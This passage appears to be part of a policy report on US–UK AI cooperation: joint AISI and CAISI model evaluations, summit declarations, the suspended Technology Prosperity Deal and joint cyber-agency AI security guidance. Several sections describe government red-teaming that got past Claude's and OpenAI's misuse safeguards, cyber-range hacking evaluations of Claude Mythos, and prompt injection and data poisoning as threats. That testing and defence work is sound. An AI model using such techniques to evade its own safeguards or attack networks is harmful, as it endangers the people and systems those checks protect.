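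For the joint tests, the American institute adapted two public benchmarks, Cybench and MLAgentBench, to run on Inspect. This made its work easier for the British institute to read and repeat.

Two tests can run on the same software and still produce different scores. The institutes tested the upgraded Claude again in December, as a comparison for o1. Its average on MLAgentBench was 49%, down from 57% a month before, while its score on the UK institute's apprentice-level challenges rose from 36% to 46%. The main changes between the two rounds were to the test setup. The US institute had raised the message limit from 60 to 100 and the number of attempts from five to ten, and the UK institute had one fewer apprentice-level task.

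These shifts are roughly as large as the margins of error, so they are not evidence that either institute made a mistake. As in the Llama exercise, though, the scores are hard to interpret without knowing the exact settings used.

### Continuing work on safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two institutes. The institutes had worked with both companies over many months, before and after launches, mainly to find weaknesses in safeguards so that the companies could fix them.

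The institutes worked on separate problems at OpenAI. CAISI, the renamed American institute, examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of receiving the report. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week. AISI reported problems, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

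Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the filters it uses to detect misuse, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One fault they found led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the fault, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company does not say which institute found which problem.

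The testers had much deeper access than the reports published in 2024 describe. Both companies supplied internal documents, unreleased safeguards and versions of their models with protections removed. The companies concluded that sustained testing uncovers more than a single test before launch. This seems right, since a team that knows a system well can look for less obvious faults and check whether a fix has worked.

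The public learned less in 2025, however. The 2024 reports were dozens of pages long and included scores, methods and admitted mistakes. In 2025 the companies wrote the main accounts, and they had an interest in presenting the work as a success. OpenAI reported that AISI considered the company's safeguards substantially stronger than before, but published no figures to show by how much. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full description of a weakness could help attackers.

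The institutes endorsed these accounts in short notices. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited the companies' in-depth access and said the work showed the value of the US–UK partnership. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) said that CAISI had completed its research and evaluations with UK AISI. Neither notice explains how the two institutes divided the work or whether they checked each other's findings.

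### Separate evaluations in 2026

Full joint reports did not become routine. UK AISI alone produced the most prominent British evaluations of 2026, which tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and a larger advance in multi-step simulated attacks.

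AISI runs these simulations on "cyber ranges", networks of virtual computers built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to a statement quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

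In the first joint test in 2024, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed all eight British tasks that required planning or carrying out an attack at apprentice level or above, and those tasks were far shorter than a 32-step attack. AISI had to replace its tests because models had become too capable for them, and it may soon have to do so again. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that AISI was already building harder simulations with active defences.

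Success on a cyber range does not show that a model could defeat a real company's security team. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, yet its release had not led to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to predicting disaster from test scores, but a weaker objection to AISI's measurements, which gave the public some evidence about Mythos from a body that was not trying to sell it.

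AISI and CAISI may still compare results in private, and the memorandum does not require them to publish together. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists both among the organisations that have tested its models. But CAISI has published none of its own assessments since June, so outsiders have had little chance to compare an American government evaluation with a British one.

### What a second institute adds

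The joint tests probably saved less money than one might expect, because each institute wrote or adapted its own tasks, prepared its own agents and analysed its own results. The main gain was that the two teams could examine more of the model's abilities while they had access to it than either could have alone. Each could also draw on other parts of its government. Experts from the National Security Agency and the US cyber agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts, and specialists in health and homeland security helped with biology. The British institute consulted the Home Office when it wrote a set of prompts asking a model for help with crimes.

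The two institutes rarely ran the same test on the same model, as scientific replication requires, though they did so with Llama. Their work on Claude's safeguards came closest otherwise. Both institutes drew on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and both got past the safeguards. The overlap took some effort, but it made the finding more credible than a result from one team would have been. The conflicting results for o1 suggest that more overlap would have been worthwhile in the hacking tests too.

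Developers may face two sets of requests, one from each institute, for access, documents and engineers' time. A company in a hurry to release a model might prefer to deal with only one institute. If so, Britain is in the weaker position, since American companies have more reason to satisfy their own government. British testers can offset this by finding faults that others miss, as OpenAI's account suggests they did in 2025.

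Even when both institutes asked for access, the developer chose which version to provide, when to provide it and how much to reveal. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that AISI missed the period when safeguards can still be changed before launch.

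## The refusal to sign in Paris and the turn from safety to security

In February 2025, less than two months after their institutes published the joint report on o1, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. Both had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration 15 months earlier, but since then Donald Trump had returned to the White House. Press reports suggested that Britain had followed the new administration's lead, but the British government denied this.

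### The statement and the two refusals

France hosted the AI Action Summit with India on 10 and 11 February. The closing statement listed broad aims and had no legal force. Signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and "sustainable for people and the planet", according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). They also wanted to stop a few companies from dominating the market, steer AI's effects on jobs, and coordinate international governance more closely, as HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported.

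*UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed the declaration, as did the EU and the African Union. HRD put the total at 64. Australia and New Zealand, both members of the Five Eyes alliance, were among the signatories.

The American government did not immediately give a reason for refusing. The closest it came was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. His main examples were two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers data protection. He also warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments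 "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

Vance was objecting to laws, and the Paris statement was not one. Its references to international frameworks and coordinated governance came closest to what he was complaining about. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* reports that the Americans also disliked other wording, including "inclusive" and "sustainable".

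According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street said Britain refused to sign because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with "harder questions" about national security. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had tried to negotiate wording that balanced opportunity with security. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce.

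The two governments' stated objections were almost opposite. Vance wanted less international regulation, while Downing Street said the statement was too vague about how global governance would work. A text that satisfied the British on governance might have been even harder for Washington to accept.

### Did Britain follow the United States?

The timing made people suspect that Britain was following the United States. Early in the afternoon of 11 February, after Vance's speech, Downing Street was still declining to comment on "live" discussions. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentioned earlier reports that Britain would refuse to sign because the Americans had raised concerns about the wording. The government made its reasons public about three hours later. Britain also had a motive to follow the Americans, since it wanted good relations with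 a president who had taken office only three weeks before.

The British reasons were also hard to match to the text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove. Lord Vallance, the science minister, offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross, wrote to a different peer about the refusal, but she repeated the two general complaints and did not quote any wording (Twycross, 2025).

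On the day Britain refused to sign, a Downing Street spokesman said, "This isn't about the US." Alex Norris, a minister, said the next morning that Britain was not simply following the Americans, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025).

Some of the record supports the denial. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had a near-final text four days before Vance spoke. Britain was not an EU member, but its officials said they had worked closely with the French throughout, so they had probably seen the text by then too and had time to form their own objections. Britain also signed a separate agreement on sustainability in Paris, which suggests that it did not share the reported American dislike of that word.

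The complaint about national security is the more convincing of Britain's two reasons for refusing to sign. At Bletchley, Britain had persuaded other governments to discuss catastrophic misuse of frontier models in some detail, and the main aims of the Paris statement barely touched on such misuse. The complaint about governance is weaker because the Bletchley Declaration also had no deadlines or compliance checks, and Britain signed it.

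On this evidence, Britain probably had some objections of its own, and the American refusal made it easier to act on them. Refusing alone would have meant a more awkward quarrel with France, the host and a close ally. The government has not published the amendments that British negotiators proposed, which, with their dates, would be much better evidence than either the press reports or the denials.

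### The two institutes drop "safety" from their names

Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle had represented Britain in Paris. The change probably took longer than three days to prepare, so it may reflect British thinking before the summit more than Vance's speech.

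Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Yet the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it had listed bias and misinformation among the risks to explore. One critic quoted by UKAuthority said the narrower scope could leave out a range of harms that the government had promised the institute would tackle.

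In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department would deal with bias, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. The institute's testing may have changed little, because its published work with the Americans in 2024 had concentrated on hacking, biology, software engineering and AI development.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute as CAISI in June 2025. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had no power to limit anyone.

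| | Britain's AISI, from February 2025 | America's CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| New or expanded work | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and a leading role in testing models from any country | Assessing rivals' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and tracking international competition in AI |
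| Risks from models that escape human control | Kyle told the institute's overseers in Parliament that Britain could not ignore them | The published list of tasks does not mention them |
| International role | Sharing research with allies | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation and securing US dominance of standards |
| What stayed the same | Testing by consent, with no power over releases | Testing by consent, and a place within NIST |

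Observers disagreed about how much had changed in Washington. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the reform as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

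MacKenzie was largely right about the technical work, since CAISI continued its testing at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. But Carvao had a point about the centre's purpose, because Lutnick had also given it the task of resisting foreign regulation.

Britain could become a target of that resistance. In her July letter, a month after CAISI received its new tasks, Twycross said Britain still intended to introduce AI legislation. She promised it would fit a broader global approach and keep the burden on business low. Parliament has not yet passed such a law, so the two mandates have not directly conflicted.

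"Security" also means different things in the two capitals. Kyle used the word to cover the risk that models themselves become dangerous without human checks, citing the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Many researchers would call that a safety problem. Washington's new mandate gave more attention to threats from other countries' AI. The two institutes can still work together on cyber attacks and biological weapons, which appear in both mandates. They may find it harder to agree on how much time to spend on dangers not yet demonstrated.

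The British institute changed its name almost four months before its American counterpart did, which makes the change hard to explain as Britain simply copying America. Kyle may have been anticipating what the new US administration would want, or he may have wanted a name that would appeal to the British public. In his letter to the committee chair, he mentions public expectations but not the United States.

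### New Delhi: both governments sign

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading the benefits of AI, particularly to developing countries. This time both governments endorsed the declaration, as did China. According to ANI's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and organisations adopted it on 21 February and three more countries joined within days. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries (including Russia and Iran), the EU and a United Nations fund for agriculture.

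The declaration has seven themes, including access to computing resources, scientific research, workforce skills and energy efficiency. On most of these, the signatories do little more than "take note" of a voluntary project, such as a charter on wider access to AI resources or the Global AI Impact Commons, which is meant to help countries copy successful uses of AI. They also recognise a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The text does not commit any country to pay for these projects or take part in them.

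The declaration's section on security is short. The signatories recognised the importance of secure AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that allow innovation. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "governance", "inclusive" or "sustainable". The last two were among the words the Americans had reportedly objected to in Paris.

Washington had not softened its position on governance. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit on 20 February that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, also dismissed international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The declaration that his government endorsed came out late the next day, according to Fortune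 (2026).

Kratsios's speech helps to explain why the Americans could sign. He spent much of it promoting a programme to export American chips, models and cloud services, with new financing for countries that could not afford them. A declaration about wider access to AI fitted well with that programme. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concluded that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while still rejecting binding rules and new international bodies.

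Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its position a year earlier, when it refused to sign the Paris statement for being unclear about global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration contains nothing on global governance and does not mention national security, so by the same criteria Britain had at least as much reason to refuse it.

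This is probably the best evidence that Britain followed the United States in Paris. Britain's decisions at the two summits matched American decisions more closely than they matched its own stated reasons. But two decisions are a very small sample. Britain may have judged that a text with such modest aims was not worth a dispute with India, or that refusing twice would damage a series of summits it had started. Clark had promised in 2025 that Britain would be an "active and eager participant" in future meetings.

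### How much a shared signature means

When almost every country signs a declaration, a shared signature is weak evidence of an alliance. The New Delhi list includes Britain and the United States, but also China, Russia and Iran. Refusals are rarer and so more informative, but the Paris refusals show only that neither Britain nor the United States was willing to sign that text. The two had given different reasons, and Australia and New Zealand, which also have close security ties with Washington, signed.

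These summit decisions also did not predict how the two governments would work together. Both institutes continued their work on safeguards in the months after Paris. In September 2026, seven months after both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models, and the declaration gave Britain no grounds to object.

About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris statement in 2025 despite the American and British refusals. The refusals may have had more influence on the next summit's declaration. India needed wording that Washington could accept if it wanted an American endorsement, and its declaration left out the contested words and any mention of governance. India also had its own reasons to focus on access and development, so the American role is uncertain. If the refusals did change the text, America's probably mattered more than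 Britain's, because an AI summit can more easily do without Britain's signature.

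## The Technology Prosperity Deal and its suspension

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, their governments' broadest agreement on AI so far, at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It also covers nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. In December the United States stopped implementing the deal because of a wider trade dispute. Talks on nuclear energy resumed in early 2026, but by late October there was little public sign that the AI programmes had restarted.

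### What the memorandum says about AI

The deal is a memorandum of understanding with no legal force. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, by the transatlantic trade association BritishAmerican Business, counts 27 commitments in the memorandum, though the text mostly lists what the two governments "intend" to do. Eight of the items concern AI, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*.

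The research items are the most detailed. American and British science agencies would set up joint programmes that use AI in biotechnology, fusion and medicine, including work on cancer and rare diseases, and would build models and datasets together. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for missions to the Moon and Mars. The memorandum mentions joint funding but does not commit either government to spend anything, and researchers would get time on public computers in both countries through existing application processes.

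The memorandum also lists "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" but does not define the phrase. After Vance's speech in Paris, American officials probably took it to mean light regulation. A British minister could still argue that a law on testing was pro-innovation because it made companies' obligations clear. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons thought the deal could shape how British law and regulation develop, according to *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*. It could do so only by persuasion, since Parliament remains free to pass any AI law.

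The governments also planned to promote American and British AI exports, offering other countries "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". American companies sell most of these products, although the wording implies that the partners are equals. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that with this deal the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack" (White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*).

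The part of the deal closest to AI governance concerns the two testing institutes, AISI and CAISI. They would work towards best practices in measuring AI models and developing standards for them, improve their understanding of the most capable models, and exchange staff. The staff exchange was a small step forward, since their 2024 memorandum had only promised to explore the idea. But the memorandum also set a minimum of one joint test, while the deal sets no minimum. Nor does the deal mention British access to unreleased American models, which the two governments were arguing about a year later.

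The White House said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. The new focus is a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", and the word "safety" appears in the nuclear section but not the AI section. The nuclear section also sets targets of two years for reviewing reactor designs and one year for licensing sites, and aims to end the use of Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The AI section has no dates or numbers, so it would be hard to show that either government had failed to carry it out.

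The remaining AI items, on secure infrastructure, computer hardware and training workers, are vaguer still.

Ministers planned to supervise this work through a working group, to be formed within six months, and formal talks on progress every year. Both timetables start when the memorandum "becomes operative", which may not be the day the governments signed it.

### The companies' pledges

American technology companies announced large investments in Britain alongside the deal. According to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*, Microsoft pledged £22 billion and Google £5 billion. Together, these pledges made up almost nine-tenths of the £31 billion total. The European's *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge* reported that Nvidia said it would deploy 120,000 of its advanced AI chips in the country, and that OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a computing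 project with Microsoft and the British company Nscale.

The memorandum contains no investment total and does not mention the companies' pledges, but press reports often treated them as part of the agreement. ARY News ran the headline *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*, and ITPro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* called the deal a "$42 billion agreement". In June 2026 Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, gave a larger figure, saying the deal had led to £300 billion of commercial activity (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

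| Published total | Where it appeared | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| £31 billion | TechRepublic | Pledges by technology companies, mostly for AI infrastructure in Britain |
| $40 billion or $42 billion | ARY News and ITPro | The same pledges, converted into dollars and rounded |
| £250 billion | The European | Investments in many industries announced around the state visit, probably in both directions |
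| £300 billion | Kyle, quoted by Martuscelli | "Commercial activity" across the Atlantic, a looser category than investment |

Only the first two rows reasonably measure the technology investments, and even those show money promised rather than spent. OpenAI's withdrawal from its campus with Nscale was separate from the American suspension. The US government could stop its own agencies from working with British ones, but that did not prevent Microsoft from building a data centre in Britain.

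### The link to the trade deal

The Technology Prosperity Deal builds on the Economic Prosperity Deal of 8 May 2025, which Britain negotiated after Trump imposed new tariffs on most imports in April. The earlier deal lowered some tariffs at once, notably on British cars and aircraft parts, but left much else for later talks. The German Marshall Fund's *The US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal* described it as a framework for future action, with digital regulation among the subjects still to negotiate. Even before Trump's state visit, a House of Commons committee found the timetable for the remaining measures unclear.

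The technology memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" this trade deal. The governments did not define substantive progress, set a date for it or name anyone to judge it, so in practice each could decide for itself whether the condition had been met. The condition mattered more to Britain, which had more to lose if the technology work stopped.

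The condition also let Washington stop cooperating sooner than the memorandum's exit clause would. Under that clause, a government that wants to end the arrangement must give written notice, and if the two governments cannot agree on an end date, cooperation continues for another 180 days. By citing the lack of progress on trade, Washington could stop work at once and resume it whenever it chose.

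On a close reading, the condition governs when the memorandum starts and does not expressly allow a government to suspend work that has already begun. Britain could have argued that the memorandum was already operating. In November 2025, AI minister Narayan told Parliament that two departments were responsible for implementing it and were working towards convening the ministerial group, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2025). But winning that argument would have achieved little, because the memorandum created no obligations for Britain to enforce.

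### Why Washington stopped

The New York Times first reported the suspension in December 2025, citing two people familiar with the decision, according to TechInformed. British officials confirmed it on 16 December. Kratsios wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the work could resume, as TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported.

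Kratsios did not say what would count as progress. Press reports, mostly relying on unnamed officials, pointed to three grievances:

- **The Digital Services Tax.** Britain takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax raises around £800 million a year, according to ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*, and most of the companies that pay it are American.
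- **The Online Safety Act.** This British law requires technology companies to protect their users from harmful content. American critics of such laws regard them as censorship.
- **Food and industrial standards.** American officials wanted Britain to relax rules that keep out some American products.

None of these disputes concerns how to test or govern frontier AI. The tax does not single out AI companies, and food standards are unrelated to AI.

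The American complaint about progress was also open to question. *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2026) reports that Britain opened a duty-free quota for 13,000 tonnes of American beef in June 2025, while the matching American quota did not start until January 2026. The two governments had reached an outline agreement on medicines only weeks before the suspension. Both had affirmed in the May 2025 trade deal that imported farm products must meet the importing country's standards, so if Washington wanted Britain to accept food produced to American standards, it was asking for more than Britain had agreed to.

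The Americans could fairly say, however, that much of the trade deal remained undone. Lentini and Adam found little movement on product standards or digital trade. They also found that the United States was behind on steel and aluminium, where British exporters were still waiting for promised quotas.

### A partial restart

Britain did not retaliate, and a government spokesperson said it wanted to resume work "as quickly as possible". In January 2026 an MP asked whether the deal had been suspended, and Narayan avoided saying yes or no, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). He said he looked forward to "resuming work", which implied that it had stopped.

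The same month, Varun Chandra, Starmer's trade envoy, met the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, at Davos. They agreed to restart the nuclear part of the deal, according to Liberal.gr's *Financial Times*, a Greek summary of a report in the British newspaper. Officials then began discussing a joint summit on fusion. Reuters could not immediately verify the newspaper's report, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026), which also summarised the report, added that the AI and quantum parts were making no progress and that the newspaper's sources considered the restart fragile.

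Work on nuclear energy was easier to begin than the AI programmes because companies already had projects that needed regulators in both countries, such as a plan by Britain's Centrica and the American firm X-energy to build reactors at Hartlepool. The AI programmes depended more on government agencies finding money and staff for joint work, which the memorandum did not require.

MPs repeatedly asked about the ministerial working group, but the replies did not say whether it existed. In February Narayan mentioned talks on "future governance and delivery timelines", according to Parallel Parliament. In April he added that ministers had hosted senior American officials at a meeting on quantum technology in London, as Parallel Parliament also records, but this was a different forum. On 5 June the department referred only to "ministerial-level discussions" (UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026)).

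On the same day in Brussels, Kyle credited the deal with £300 billion of commercial activity. In May, Lentini and Adam had described it as "currently paused". They said most of its workstreams had been inactive for months, with only limited contact on nuclear energy.

If the memorandum had taken effect when the governments signed it, the working group would have been due by March 2026 and the first annual review by September. Neither government has announced that either took place. They could argue that neither deadline has started to run because the memorandum never became operative, but that would mean Britain's largest technology agreement with the United States is not yet in effect.

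Meanwhile, in February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for his 10% tariff on most British goods did not allow him to impose tariffs. His administration imposed a temporary 10% charge on imports under another law and began more investigations that could lead to new tariffs. British negotiators were therefore trying to show progress on a trade deal while the tariffs it started from kept changing.

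### The dispute over the tax

American pressure on Britain over its Digital Services Tax grew in the summer of 2026. In June Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes, and said the tariffs would override any trade agreement with Britain. Greer repeated the threat in August but set no deadline, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. It also reported that the United States had suspended the technology deal partly to win concessions on the tax.

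Two days after Greer's warning became public, the British government signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). According to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, ministers were willing to discuss the tax but expected to replace it only once a "global solution" was in place. British governments had described the tax as a stopgap until then since its introduction in 2020.

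Burnham had less room to compromise than Starmer. Before taking office he had suggested he would enforce technology rules more firmly and drop what he saw as his predecessor's boosterism. But PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that, days before he became prime minister, British diplomats were assuring Trump's officials that he would not target American technology firms. In a September letter published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), civil society organisations urged him to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies.

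By late October, Kirkwood found that the deal had only partly revived and that talks on online safety and the tax, which Britain still had, remained stalled.

### Investment and influence, or dependence

Starmer called the deal "a generational stepchange" in relations with the United States. His government argued that it would bring American money and computing power to Britain and give British scientists and officials a part in developing the technology and its standards.

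The investment argument has some force, because Britain cannot build frontier AI infrastructure on this scale with public money alone, and companies did announce very large projects. But it is hard to tell how much the deal contributed, since Microsoft and Google already had large businesses in Britain and might have invested without it. The government has published no estimate of what they would have spent without the deal, and Kyle's £300 billion figure does not show how much investment the deal caused.

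The argument that the deal would give Britain influence over standards rests mainly on the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, CAISI, already used British software and worked with AISI on guidance for other countries, so British methods could already reach American practice. The memorandum would have helped by adding staff exchanges. But this influence came from AISI's expertise and predated the deal, so it is a better argument for funding AISI than for the deal.

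Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* dismissed the agreement as an announcement without real commitments that let politicians claim success and big companies associate themselves with the government, to the detriment of British firms. Kirkwood worried more that Britain might give up its power to regulate technology in return for closer ties with Washington.

These criticisms conflict, because a memorandum with no commitments cannot take away Parliament's right to regulate. The pressure on British regulation came from American tariffs and the decision to make technology cooperation conditional on trade, and would probably have existed without the memorandum. Trump's administration had been threatening countries with tariffs over digital taxes since February 2025, seven months before the Chequers signing.

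So far, the evidence shows that the United States has put pressure on Britain but won few concessions. Britain has kept its digital services tax, its online safety law and its food standards. It is harder to measure what ministers decided not to propose. For example, the government was still promising an AI bill in July 2025 but has not introduced one. Fear of an American reaction may be one reason, but the government had already delayed the bill before the technology deal existed.

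The concern about dependence is better founded. If the companies had built everything they announced, more of Britain's AI computing would have run on American chips in data centres controlled by American firms. That would have given British researchers and businesses capacity they lack, but left them more exposed to American export controls and those firms' decisions. *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, also pointed to a political imbalance. Britain wanted the deal to show that it could attract investment after Brexit, while the United States saw Britain as one partner among many.

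The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025, weeks after its deal with Britain. The format spread quickly mainly because Washington offered it, and these agreements are also non-binding. BISI saw the suspension as a signal to France, Italy, Spain and other countries with digital taxes that they could lose American cooperation if they kept those taxes.

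### Cooperation that did not depend on trade

The suspension did not stop the two testing institutes from working together. Their 2024 memorandum was a separate agreement, and the terms of the 2025 deal leave existing agreements unaffected. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting of the institutes' network the same month Washington halted the deal. In September 2026 the two defence ministries announced a new partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), although the tax dispute was unresolved.

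AI cooperation thus continued where it had its own agreement and the support of a security agency or testing body, but stalled where it depended on trade negotiators. Cooperation could also be disrupted without any link to trade, as when the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models that same September. But the trade condition added a risk unrelated to AI, because a dispute over beef or search engines might end a three-year research project planned under the memorandum.

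Linking scientific cooperation to trade can also help, because it gives trade ministers and heads of government a reason to care about the science and allows a package with something for each side. Kyle said the governments had negotiated the technology deal in three months, which is fast for an agreement covering so many agencies. But the same political attention made the deal attractive as leverage. Stopping joint research did little harm to the United States, and it embarrassed a British government that had presented the deal as a major achievement.

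Britain has begun to look for other partners. Kyle proposed a similar technology deal with the EU in June 2026, and at a summit later that year the two sides agreed to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027. It could cover AI security and safety, quantum technology and online safety, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* The summit also produced an agreement on food and plant standards. Closer alignment with European food rules would make it harder for Britain to accept American ones, which was reportedly one of the concessions Washington wanted in return for restarting the technology deal.

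## Joint security guidance from the two countries' cyber agencies

British and American cyber agencies kept publishing joint advice on AI security after the Technology Prosperity Deal was suspended. They began in November 2023 and issued two more documents in May and June 2026, when most work under the deal had stopped. The advice is voluntary, but some of it now appears in a European standard.

### The guidelines of November 2023

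The first document, the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, came out on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work. Its main partner was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks and critical infrastructure.

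Twenty-three agencies and ministries from 18 countries signed the guidelines. The countries were the Five Eyes members, seven other European countries, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Chile and Nigeria. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* called the guidelines the first of their kind "to be agreed globally", which overstated their reach, given that only 18 countries were involved. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign them.

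The agencies wanted to protect AI systems from attackers, who might corrupt a model's training data (data poisoning) or feed a language model text that makes it misbehave (prompt injection). The advice covers all machine learning, not only frontier models. It is mainly for "providers", the organisations that put an AI system on the market or into service, including those that build on somebody else's model.

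NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* divides the work into four stages. In the first, secure design, providers decide what to build and which threats to plan for. The agencies advise them to treat any imported model as untrusted code, scan it and open it in an isolated environment, because a model file can contain hidden code that runs when someone loads it.

The guidance on secure development covers suppliers, documentation and engineering shortcuts that cause problems later. Providers should know where their models, data and prompts are, and be able to restore a known good version after an attack.

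The third stage is secure deployment. As soon as a provider has trained a model, it should calculate and share a cryptographic hash of the model file, which is a short code derived from the file's contents. If a customer's copy produces a different hash, the customer knows that somebody changed the file or that it was damaged in transit.

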